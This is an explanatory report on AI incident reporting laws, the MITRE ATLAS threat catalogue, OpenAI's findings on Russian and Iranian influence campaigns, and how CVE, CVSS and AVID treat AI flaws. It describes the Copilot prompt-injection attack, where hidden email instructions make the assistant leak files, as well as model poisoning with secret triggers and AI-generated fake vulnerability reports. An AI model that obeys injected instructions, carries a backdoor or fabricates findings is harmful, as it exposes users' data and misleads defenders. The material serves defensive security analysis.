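GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, along with incidents during training, testing and a company's internal use of its models. It also calls for independent investigations of the more serious cases, and for developers to make plans to fix the failures and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach supports the case for independence. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine what had happened, and their report gave the public far more detail than an SB 53 form would have. But OpenAI limited them to an 18-day period starting on 26 June, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. An investigator with legal powers would not need to accept those conditions.

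Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, written for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, want the law to cover more than frontier models. New York defines frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them. Matias and Zhang argue that an AI agent's risk depends more on how independently it acts, where people use it and what tools it has. A small model with access to a company's bank account could do more damage than a large one that only answers questions.

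They also point out that the developer of an open-weight model, which anybody can download, often cannot see how people use it. If such a model goes wrong on a hospital's own computers, the hospital may be the only organisation that knows. They therefore want reports from the whole supply chain, including the businesses that build and use agents.

This seems right about where the information is, and other industries offer some support. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews nine safety-critical industries in the United States. In aviation, one study estimated that the regulator's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports come through one central system, but air traffic staff contribute 7% of all reports and add details to another 7%.

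The drawback is that counting every agent with some independence and access to a web browser would bring a huge number of ordinary businesses under the law. By early 2026, according to Matias and Zhang, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools. A workable rule would therefore also need a minimum level of harm or danger. Matias and Zhang propose infrastructure to make reporting cheaper, which would help small businesses more than more paperwork would.

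Near misses raise the same problem even for a single developer. Suppose a company runs ten million agent tests a year, and the agent does something it should not in one of every 10,000. Reporting each case would mean 1,000 reports a year, or about four every working day. Most would be trivial, and officials could easily overlook the one that resembled the German wiki. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi (2026) notes that California still has to decide, among other things, how to sort incoming reports.

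Reporting rules can limit the number of reports companies have to file. The EU code lets companies group similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring short reports on a wide range of events and detailed ones on a narrower range. They would also let companies report many non-urgent events periodically, or send a simple notice first and the details after dealing with the problem. This answers much of the objection about volume, because a short notice takes little work and officials can ask for more when something looks important.

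Confidentiality is a harder problem. A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that it could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. It could expose trade secrets, or show attackers a weakness that other companies have not fixed. According to act legal, the European Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this does not stop anyone from using the facts in the report.

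GovAI proposes testing "safe harbours", which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly. However, a careless company could use a report to escape responsibility for damage to others. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely both help an industry learn and hold companies accountable, because people are reluctant to volunteer information to an agency that may fine them. They suggest that governments may need separate systems for the two purposes. Aviation divides up its reporting extensively, with at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers.

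California's secrecy rules protect companies that report but also make it hard to tell whether the law is working. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If the first annual summary lists few incidents or none, that could mean that little went wrong, that companies failed to notice or report problems, or that the threshold is too high. Readers couldn't tell which from the summary's combined figures alone.

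## How threat catalogues record malicious use

A threat catalogue records attackers' goals, methods and targets, and how good the evidence is that a method works. A company that wants to keep attackers out needs this information, including for methods that have not yet hurt anyone. Reporting laws mostly deal with how much damage an AI system did.

### What an ATLAS record contains

MITRE ATLAS is based on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, MITRE worked with Microsoft and others on the first version, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, in 2020 and relaunched it as ATLAS in 2021. An early release note, MITRE's *October 2021* (2021), lists 16 tactics, 14 of them imported from ATT&CK. The overlap makes sense because someone who wants to tamper with a company's AI model may have to break into its network first.

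A *tactic* is what the attacker is trying to achieve at one stage of an attack, and a *technique* is a way of achieving it. Some techniques have narrower *sub-techniques*. A *mitigation* is a safeguard. A *case study* breaks one attack into steps and links them to techniques, so a reader can go from a method to examples of its use. In these terms, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot would look roughly like this:

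| Part of the record | In the Copilot case |
|---|---|
| Tactic | Getting private data out of the organisation ("exfiltration") |
| Technique | Prompt injection, through text that the assistant reads |
| Target | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| Evidence | Aim Labs built a working version; no known use by attackers |
| Mitigation | For example, limits on what the assistant can send outside |

Each technique also has a "maturity" rating, which MITRE added in September 2025. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines the lowest level, "feasible", as shown to work in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. The rating applies to the technique in general, so prompt injection can count as realized because someone used it against one assistant, even if nobody has used it against Copilot.

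CyberDefenders describes the case studies in ATLAS as "real attacks on real systems". This is true only if experiments by researchers count as real attacks. In a 2021 case study called "Confusing Antimalware Neural Networks", researchers at the security company Kaspersky attacked one of the company's own malware detectors. Such experiments belong in ATLAS because defenders want to know about a method before criminals use it, but including them means that the number of case studies can't be used as a count of crimes.

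ATLAS has grown quickly:

| Date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | Not given | 15 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| 2026 | 16 | 170, probably including sub-techniques | | 35 | 57 |

The November figures come from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, and the 2026 figures from an undated page by the training company EC-Council. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, so the current totals may be higher.

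The growth partly reflects the effort people have put into finding new entries. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) credits one project with helping to add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. Much of that work concerned language models and AI agents, which hardly anyone was using in 2021.

### How a security team uses it

Suppose a company is about to give its staff an AI assistant that can read their mail and files. Its security team could use ATLAS like this:

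1. The team lists what the assistant can read, what it can do and who can put text in front of it.
2. It goes through the tactics and picks out the techniques that could apply. If the company rents the model from a supplier, for example, tampering with the original training data is mainly the supplier's problem.
3. It sorts those techniques by maturity, using a filter that Cunningham (2026) lists among MITRE's recent additions. Realized techniques usually come first, though a merely feasible one may deserve attention if it would do enormous damage.
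4. It tries the chosen techniques on a test copy of the assistant, then checks which of the listed mitigations are missing.

Vectra AI says about 70% of the mitigations correspond to existing security controls. The company sells security products, so this is a rough guide at best, but it is plausible given how much of ATLAS came from ATT&CK.

ATLAS can also help a team decide where to concentrate its defences. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE analysed incidents involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. The analysts matched attackers' behaviour to ATLAS techniques, diagrammed the order of the steps and looked for "chokepoints", the techniques that attackers rely on.

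For example, suppose the company's team finds five ways to get hidden instructions to the assistant: emails, shared documents, calendar invitations, web pages and chat messages. Filtering all five would be a lot of work, and the team may have missed a sixth. But if every route to stolen data ends with the assistant sending something to an outside address, restricting that one step would protect against all of them. That restriction would not stop an attacker who only wanted the assistant to delete files.

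There is less evidence on whether any of this reduces successful attacks. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a box-ticking exercise, and suggested ATLAS as a remedy. This is useful experience from people who build software, but Thoughtworks did not compare teams that use ATLAS with teams that don't.

### Attacks made with AI

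ATLAS mainly covers attacks on AI systems. ATT&CK is becoming a better place to start when investigating attacks made with AI. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October release of ATT&CK added AI-enabled techniques and a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. ATT&CK is also much larger than ATLAS. It has 706 techniques and sub-techniques for attacks on organisations' computer systems, and it has records for 182 attacking groups. MITRE has a separate framework for fraud.

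AI companies' reports on the misuse of their own models are the other main source. In one case, OpenAI described people who used its models to draft phishing emails in several languages and get help with scanning software. It labelled the activity with categories such as "LLM-Assisted Social Engineering", disabled the accounts and shared technical clues with other companies. It concluded that these people mainly wanted to do their existing work a bit more efficiently.

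An AI company can see how people use its models in ways that a journalist cannot. OpenAI (2025) says it looks for patterns of behaviour rather than judging single exchanges. For example, a request to polish an article about the Middle East is innocent in itself, but suspicious if the same people are polishing articles under seven false names.

### The Russian and Iranian campaigns

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI described two campaigns in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. It named the Iranian campaign "Bogus Bylines" and the Russian one "Dark Clark", after Mia Clark, the invented head of a think tank. For each campaign, the report covers the people behind it, their methods, the internal reports they wrote and the campaign's effects.

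The Russian operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) reports that they ran a fake think tank, the Social Research Center, whose local staff apparently did not know who they were working for. The operators also spread fake recordings. In one, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government denied.

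The Iranian operators offered articles on the US-Iran war to small and medium-sized publications. Almost 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026 (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which drew few likes or replies.

People outside OpenAI can check some of this, but the most important evidence is in the company's own records:

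| OpenAI's finding | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| The operators of Dark Clark wrote to ChatGPT mostly in Russian and appeared to be in Russia | Very little, because OpenAI holds the prompts and connection records |
| False claims spread in Ecuador and Bolivia | The fact-checks and official denials are public, but they do not show who made the fakes |
| The think tank's local staff did not know that Russians controlled it | A journalist could interview the staff |
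| Seven invented journalists published almost 100 articles | Part of it: OpenAI did not name the outlets, but NBC News found at least 21 articles by four of the journalists in the Middle East Monitor |

The NBC News count comes from NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), which also describes events in Peru. The Russian operators said they had posed as an education authority there and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported on one event. After a Polish news story about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland.

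The news stories are public, but the claim that Russians were behind the school event depends heavily on reports that the operators wrote for their bosses. The operators had an obvious reason to exaggerate, and OpenAI found that they sometimes took credit for things they had not done. OpenAI investigated the effects itself, but outsiders can't easily judge how well it separated the real successes from the boasts.

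OpenAI did not attribute Dark Clark to a particular Russian agency, but it pointed to links with Politology, an organisation reportedly descended from the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin's operations. Part of the evidence is that the operators asked ChatGPT about Politology "far more" than about any other Russian organisation. This suggests they worked for Politology, but they could also have been asking about a competitor. OpenAI thought the Iranian campaign looked like the work of a commercial firm for hire, but could not identify the firm.

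OpenAI also rated the campaigns' impact on a six-point scale. Most of the influence campaigns it tracks score 1 or 2, but it gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4. The scale measures how far a campaign's material spreads beyond its own accounts, so a high score does not mean that the material changed anyone's mind. In an earlier case, OpenAI gave the public part of a campaign a low 2 and said it had too little evidence to rate the covert part.

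### How much the AI mattered

Company reports can easily make AI seem more necessary to a campaign than it was. The operators of the Dark Clark campaign mostly used ChatGPT to write updates for their superiors. Only a minority of the work was fake material made with AI, and the think tank's human staff produced most of its research. Much of the campaign could probably have gone ahead without ChatGPT, so parts of it might fail the AI Incident Database's test of whether the same harm would have happened anyway.

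AI seems to have mattered more to the Iranians. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher, told NPR he thinks an Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years ago to write articles that legitimate outlets would publish.

Linvill also points out that using AI as a shortcut helped get the Russians caught. This is a reason to be careful with company reports as a sample of malicious use, since they describe only people the company detected. They are also likely to miss people who run open-weight models privately. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) acknowledges that the same people may use different companies' models at different stages of an operation, so each company may see only part of it.

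The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) relies on company analyses for its statement that attackers are using AI in real cyberattacks. It finds many documented cases of AI being used for scams, blackmail and similar crimes, but little systematic data on how common or severe they are. If AI companies describe twice as many malicious campaigns next year, that could mean misuse has doubled or detection has improved.

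### Looking for threats that ATLAS lacks

Comparing ATLAS with other sources can reveal gaps in it. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, collected 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. They used a system built on GPT-4o to extract the attackers' methods, the weaknesses involved and the stage of development affected from more than 300 papers. They also examined 854 machine-learning code repositories and a database of known weaknesses in Python software.

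ATLAS did not cover several reported threats. In one, an attacker queries a commercial language model to steal it. In another, a model leaks private data memorised during training. In a third, an attacker uses a model's own comparisons between possible answers to refine an attack on it.

A threat described in a research paper may be a new variety of something ATLAS already lists, so the comparison does not show that ATLAS was missing 67 of the 93 threats. For example, ATLAS already had a general technique for copying a model by querying it, and the first "missing" threat is arguably a more specific version of that entry. The comparison also goes out of date quickly. ATLAS had 33 case studies by September 2025, so Foundjem and colleagues either used an older version or left some out.

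The labels need checking too. Foundjem and colleagues name convolutional neural networks, a design used mostly for images, among the most frequently attacked models, but their examples include GPT-2, a language model with a different design. The most common weaknesses in the code repositories, such as failing to check inputs properly, are ordinary software faults. They matter to anyone running an AI system, but they fit better in a vulnerability database than in a catalogue of attacks on AI.

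The AI Incident Database probably contributed so few threats because many of its incidents don't involve an attack on an AI system and because news stories rarely give enough technical detail.

In 2026, Krawczyk and colleagues published a review of threat intelligence, the work of collecting, analysing and sharing information about attackers. They searched Google Scholar and Scopus with six search terms, followed up the references and sorted the available sources into those about vulnerabilities, incidents and attackers. They consider ATLAS better suited to day-to-day security work than most alternatives, because a company can feed it directly into its existing threat intelligence.

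Krawczyk and colleagues find a lack of information that security software could use to recognise an attack on AI. Conventional threat intelligence includes "indicators of compromise", clues such as the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. The equivalent for AI might be the fingerprint of a poisoned model. However, an exact fingerprint no longer matches if someone alters the model slightly, so the researchers discuss ways to measure how similar a new model or dataset is to a known bad one.

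Some of the statistics they repeat are doubtful. They cite an analysis of 500 attacks from a dataset named after ATLAS, in which 53.6% targeted weaknesses in models, 35.2% data and 11.2% deployment. The 500 attacks cannot all be ATLAS case studies, because the largest recent count of those is 57.

### A common record for security incidents

Companies have also had no standard way to describe an attack on their AI. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues proposed one in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (December 2024) and have since revised it. They interviewed twelve specialists in 2024 about what a report should contain, then tested the results on real incidents. In late 2025, the European standards body ETSI chose their scheme as the basis for a standard.

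The scheme has separate records for vulnerabilities and incidents, because one weakness can lead to several incidents and one incident can involve several weaknesses. The vulnerability record describes the AI system, its intended use, its suppliers and the kind of attack that the weakness allows. The incident record describes what happened and what followed. Knowing the suppliers matters because a fault in a widely used model may affect hundreds of unconnected companies.

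Bieringer and colleagues found that different people applying the scheme identified similar topics, but that a language model like ChatGPT was of limited use for this. That is another reason for caution about Foundjem and colleagues' automated extraction, although the two tasks were not identical.

Bieringer and colleagues count an event as an AI security incident only if it affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and also leads to harm. By this definition, the Copilot flaw was a vulnerability rather than an incident, because it had no known victims. The Russian and Iranian campaigns would not count either, because ChatGPT was working normally. Bieringer and colleagues put such cases in a separate category, the offensive use of AI.

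### What has no attacker

Amazon's hiring tool does not belong in any of these records. Nobody attacked it or used it to attack anyone, so there is no attacker's goal or method to describe. For this reason, Bieringer and colleagues call unethical uses of AI fundamentally different from security incidents.

The hiring tool's case would belong in ATLAS if a malicious employee had added doctored applications to the training data to make the tool reject women. That would be poisoning, although the harm to the women would be the same as without an attack. An applicant who hid instructions in a CV to get a better score would also be using a known technique, prompt injection.

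A security team that used only ATLAS to review a hiring tool could correctly conclude that the tool was secure without comparing the scores it gave to equally qualified men and women.

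## How software vulnerability databases treat flaws in AI

A security team that reads about prompt injection in ATLAS still has to find out whether its company's AI assistant has that weakness. For ordinary software, the team would look in CVE, which began in 1999 according to Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*. Three other systems supplement CVE entries. The table uses the Microsoft 365 Copilot fault as an example.

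| System | What it adds | For the Copilot fault |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | An identifier and a short description | CVE-2025-32711 |
| CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) | The general kind of weakness | CWE-74, injection |
| CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) | A severity score from 0 to 10 | 9.3 from Microsoft, 7.5 from NIST |
| NVD (National Vulnerability Database) | NIST's copy of the CVE list, with extra details | NIST's own score and a standard product name |

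MITRE manages CVE, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA oversees it. More than 530 organisations can issue identifiers, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Microsoft is one of them, so it numbered and described the fault in its own product.

CWE is a list of more than 900 weaknesses that can lead to vulnerabilities. For example, failing to separate instructions from data is a weakness, and the specific instance of it in Copilot is a vulnerability. Cisco describes the first AI-related entries, from July 2024, including one for software that uses an AI model's output without checking it. A later entry, CWE-1427, covers prompt injection. CIRCL's *CWE 1427* lists it as a special case of "command injection" (CWE-77).

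The Copilot record is not classified under the new entry. In August 2025, a copy at the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE listed the flaw as CWE-77, and the record now lists it as CWE-74, which is broader still. Anyone who searches for prompt injection by its CWE number will therefore miss one of the best-known cases.

### From discovery to patch

Reddy and Gujral and the record on GCVE give the main dates:

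- January 2025: Aim Labs builds a working attack and reports it privately to Microsoft.
- 9 April: Microsoft reserves the identifier. The public record is still empty.
- May: Microsoft fixes the fault on its own servers.
- 11 June: Microsoft publishes the record, and Aim Labs publishes its research. The NVD has a copy within an hour.
- 14 June: CISA adds its assessment that attackers could automate the attack and that the technical impact would be "total".

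Aim Labs kept the method secret for five months because publishing it in January would have let attackers use it while Copilot was still vulnerable.

With ordinary software, a company looks up which versions have the fault and updates them. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so its record has no version number, and customers had nothing to install. They could still use the record to ask Microsoft whether anyone had taken their data before May. Many AI products also run on the vendor's servers, so CVE is less useful as a list of repairs for these products.

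### Working out a score

CVSS version 3.1 scores a vulnerability using the answers to eight questions. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) lists the possible answers and the numbers assigned to them.

Suppose a stranger can attack an email assistant over the internet at will, without an account and without the user doing anything. The attack exposes all the private data the assistant can reach, but the stranger cannot change anything or stop the assistant from working. Seven of the answers are:

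| Question | Answer | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attack come from? | Network | 0.85 |
| How complex is it? | Low | 0.77 |
| What privileges does the attacker need? | None | 0.85 |
| Does a user have to do anything? | No | 0.85 |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | 0.56 |
| Loss of integrity (unauthorised changes) | None | 0 |
| Loss of availability | None | 0 |

The eighth question, "scope", is whether the attack crosses a security boundary and affects something beyond the faulty component. The answer decides which formula to use. If it does not cross one, NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives this calculation:

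1. Ease of attack: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887
2. Combined loss: 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0) = 0.56
3. Impact: 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595
4. Score: 3.887 + 3.595 = 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5

Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as "high", and scores of 9.0 or above count as "critical". NIST gave the Copilot fault these same answers and so the same score, 7.5. Microsoft scored it 9.3 because it answered two questions differently, judging that the attack crossed a security boundary and caused some loss of integrity.

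Changing one answer at a time shows how much each matters:

| Answers | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's | 7.5 | High |
| NIST's, but a user has to do something | 6.5 | Medium |
| NIST's, with some loss of integrity | 8.2 | High |
| NIST's, but the attack crosses a boundary | 8.6 | High |
| Microsoft's (some loss of integrity and a boundary crossed) | 9.3 | Critical |

Microsoft's answer on the boundary seems reasonable, since Reddy and Gujral describe an outsider's email getting Copilot to release internal files. Both scorers decided that the attack needed no user action, which is less clear-cut. The victim had to ask Copilot a question that made it read the email, though they did not have to click on anything. The scorers presumably did not count the question because asking questions is how people normally use an assistant.

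The CVSS formula looks arbitrary. The version for attacks that cross a boundary raises one term to the 15th power, and Mell and colleagues found no published explanation for this. The maintainers first rated some real vulnerabilities by judgement, then hired mathematicians to find an equation that roughly reproduced the ratings.

To check the result, Mell and colleagues had 12 experts from the group that maintains CVSS compare 66 common combinations of answers. The official scores differed from the closest set of scores consistent with the experts' judgements by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. The equation therefore represents its maintainers' opinions quite well, but the study did not test whether higher scores go with more actual damage. NIST and Microsoft chose different answers for the Copilot fault, and their scores were 1.8 points apart, so the choice of answers mattered far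 more in that case than the equation.

### What the score leaves out

The basic CVSS score is designed to exclude where people use a product. Reddy and Gujral report that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, but the score would be the same if only 12 had. It would also be the same whether the stolen files were harmless or contained the addresses of people hiding from violent partners. An organisation can adjust the result for its own circumstances using CVSS's optional "environmental" score, but it has to calculate that score itself.

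The score also contains no estimate of how often attacks happen, so a 9.3 measures severity rather than risk in the EU AI Act's sense. The record has separate fields for CISA's note that it knew of no exploitation and for EPSS, a statistical forecast of the chance that attackers will try to exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. In November 2026, EPSS gave the Copilot fault a 7% chance, higher than for about 94% of vulnerabilities. That is strange for a fault that Microsoft fixed in May 2025, and a good reason not to rely on the forecast alone.

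AI complicates scoring because the same attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose instructions hidden in emails succeed once in every 20 emails. An attacker could send 20, so a scorer might reasonably rate the attack's complexity as low, but it would then get the same score as an attack that always works.

Amazon's hiring tool would probably score zero, however many people it harmed. Marking women down does not expose secrets, let an outsider alter data or take the system offline, so the formula would count its impact as zero and give a score of zero.

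### Which flaws in AI qualify

A vulnerability qualifies for a CVE identifier only if it compromises a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The CVE programme has had a working group on AI since August 2024, according to the security company Zafran. One of the group's early conclusions was that a prompt injection generally does not justify an identifier if it merely gets past a filter, but can if it exposes personal data or causes another familiar security failure. The Copilot fault clearly belongs in the second category.

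By October 2025, the group had drafted a playbook for companies that release products containing AI. According to minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the playbook covered prompt injection and "model deserialization bugs", in which a program runs malicious code hidden in a model file while loading it. The group thought most problems arise in the applications built around AI models, not in the models themselves. The board still wanted more precise guidance on what distinguishes a vulnerability from a general weakness or a method of exploiting one.

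NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for a similar position at length. Its main comparison is with a website that passes whatever a visitor types straight to its database, which lets the visitor extract private records by typing database commands. The fault is the website's, because the database is working as designed. NVIDIA argues that a model responding to a malicious prompt is likewise working normally, and that the application should have controlled who could query the model and checked its output.

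Before giving a model an identifier, NVIDIA would ask whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that broke security, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help people find and fix it. It thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no. The second question is a good one because if 1,000 language models are all vulnerable to malicious prompts, 1,000 records of this would give a security team no new information.

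NVIDIA allows one exception, for deliberately poisoned models. People can identify the specific altered model file and stop using it, although NVIDIA would often prefer to handle such cases by checking where models and data come from.

NVIDIA has an interest in the outcome because it releases AI models, and its proposal would keep them from having public vulnerability records. But it also makes software for running models, and under its proposal flaws in that software would still get identifiers.

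The table shows how these arguments apply to five cases. The last answer is an inference from CVE's definition.

| Flaw | CVE identifier? |
|---|---|
| Instructions in an email make an assistant leak files | Yes, for the assistant |
| A program runs malicious code when it loads a model file | Yes, for the program |
| A prompt gets a chatbot past its content filter, with no other effect | Generally no |
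| Someone poisons a model so that it misbehaves on a secret signal | Possibly, for the model |
| A hiring tool marks women down | No |

### What this leaves without a register

The weakest part of NVIDIA's argument is the claim that a model is working as designed. Suppose a company releases a model that has memorised patients' records from its training data, and 500 clinics build applications on it. Each clinic can filter the output, but only the developer can remove the records from the model. Assigning the model one identifier would alert all 500 clinics much sooner than finding the leak separately in each application. The problem is also as specific to that model file as deliberate poisoning would be.

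Biased output can be just as specific. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) has a report on country bias that names the model, so people could repeat the test and switch to another model. The flaw passes NVIDIA's second test, but it does not breach security, so it does not fit CVE even on a generous reading.

Database maintainers must also decide what to record when a flaw appears only some of the time. A program that crashes on a certain input will usually crash every time, but a chatbot might give a harmful answer in only three conversations out of 1,000. Such a flaw needs a statistical test. Someone also has to decide what rate is unacceptable, and CVE has no agreed threshold.

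*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a 2025 study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, found that 36% of the vendors had no channel for reporting flaws. Of the policies that existed, 91% accepted reports of flaws defined by traditional security goals, the most consistently accepted kind, and 71% accepted reports of prompt injection.

*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) used software to find 312,868 security-related discussions about AI projects on the sites Hugging Face and GitHub. Fewer than 0.1% had a CVE identifier, which suggests that someone who checks only CVE will miss a lot of what developers already know. CVE did not necessarily miss more than 300,000 vulnerabilities, because many discussions may concern the same fault, or a fault that turned out not to exist.

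### AVID

AVID, an open-source database from the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, accepts reports of bias as well as security faults. Unlike the AI Incident Database, it is meant to contain enough detail for others to reproduce a problem in a particular model or dataset.

AVID now has four types of report, according to how much evidence there is:

- An *issue* rests on one example or a handful.
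- An *advisory* rests on several incidents.
- A *measurement* has data and a numerical result.
- A *detection* is a measurement that crosses a threshold or passes a statistical test.

This suits AI better than a simple yes or no. A screenshot of a chatbot revealing someone's phone number would be an issue. A finding that it did so in three of 1,000 attempts would be a measurement, which would become a detection if the tester had set the limit at one in 1,000.

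AVID has few entries. In March 2026, Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities, all from 2022 and 2023, and 10 reports. A rebuild in 2026 added 277 reports, but many of these come from CVE itself or from automated tests of language models. AVID's highlighted examples include two faults in AI products that CVE would accept anyway: one lets people bypass a product's access controls, and the other lets them reach files they should not.

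AVID has also paused adding vulnerability records to concentrate on reports, because "AI vulnerability" still has no settled definition. This is sensible, since a premature definition could exclude useful evidence. However, a company that wants to know whether a particular model is biased is unlikely to find the answer in a few hundred reports, and the absence of a report is not evidence that the model is fair.

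### Flaws in AI and flaws found by AI

People are also using AI to search all kinds of software for vulnerabilities, which creates a problem for CVE that has little to do with AI products. If an AI model finds a mistake in a 20-year-old printer driver, the resulting record is about the driver. The Copilot fault, by contrast, was a flaw in AI that human researchers found.

Counts of flaws in AI depend heavily on the definition. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI agents to classify about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025 and found that roughly 2,000 (1.57%) concerned AI. Two-thirds of those were traditional faults in software that AI systems rely on. About 0.5% of all the records involved attacks aimed at the AI itself. By contrast, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report from the security company Trend Micro, count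 2,130 AI-related records in 2025 alone.

Even the larger count of AI-related records is a small share of all CVE records. In November, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the year's total had passed 100,000. If AI-related records doubled from Girnus and colleagues' figure for 2025, they would make up only about 4% of 100,000. The surge in total records is therefore poor evidence that AI products are becoming less secure.

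It is harder to say how many of the 100,000 were found by AI, because records often do not show who found a fault. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) has a similar problem identifying the vulnerabilities that companies found in their own products, because some of the companies' announcements credit nobody.

More records do not necessarily mean more danger either. At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July, Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued that CVE is a naming system and that its growth partly reflects more organisations reporting what they find. Another speaker, Robert Hansen, said that the number of published vulnerabilities was growing much faster than the number attackers use. Finding a fault leaves attackers with one fewer to use if someone fixes it, but many participants said that they could not keep up with the repairs.

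### Invented vulnerabilities

Some of the new records describe faults that do not exist. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the security company JFrog had examined 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented faults included supposedly critical ones in SQLite, a widely used database program. One of the 55 CVEs had the maximum severity score of 10, and the invented records reached the NVD.

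An experienced engineer might notice that the faulty code is not there, but an AI agent told to fix every critical vulnerability might change working software to repair a fault that does not exist, and perhaps break the software.

False reports are also becoming harder to recognise. Madison Ficorilli of GitHub told a security conference that there was an endless stream of inaccurate AI-generated reports in the first four months of 2026. The models have since improved and most of their reports are now valid, but the false ones are so convincing that "fixing" the supposed fault can be quicker than disproving it.

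Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA told the CVE forum that AI models tend to give severity scores that are too high when people ask for a number directly. Their scores are more accurate when they answer the CVSS questions one at a time, and a person can then at least see which answer is wrong.

### Less checking by NIST

On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer try to add details to every CVE record in the NVD. Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025. NIST had analysed almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but at that pace it would get through less than half of 2026's records.

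NIST still adds every CVE to the NVD, but it now prioritises certain groups for analysis, including flaws in software that it classes as critical. It still prioritises those on CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. It labels the rest "lowest priority" and does not schedule them for immediate analysis. It put unanalysed records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. Anyone can email NIST to request an analysis, but NIST promises one only as resources allow.

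NIST has also stopped routinely giving its own severity score when the organisation that issued the identifier has already provided one. If Microsoft published the Copilot fault today, users would probably see Microsoft's score of 9.3 but not NIST's 7.5. Microsoft's score was higher, so the change would not have hidden a serious fault. But a vendor could score its own product too leniently, and readers will now be less likely to notice.

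The policy is reasonable given the numbers, since a quick analysis of software that runs hospitals is worth more than a thorough one of an obscure program. But it could leave gaps for AI, because a new AI tool may have access to a small company's mail and files without being used widely enough to get priority. NIST says that low-priority faults can significantly affect the systems that have them. In August, NIST asked the public how to modernise the database, including with AI (Poireault, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, Infosecurity Magazine).

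### Letting AI companies issue identifiers

The CVE programme has given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to issue identifiers for vulnerabilities that their models find in certain software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires a person to validate each finding and the company to provide reproducible evidence. If companies follow these rules, the rules should keep out invented vulnerabilities like the SQLite ones. The pilot runs for six months, followed by a review.

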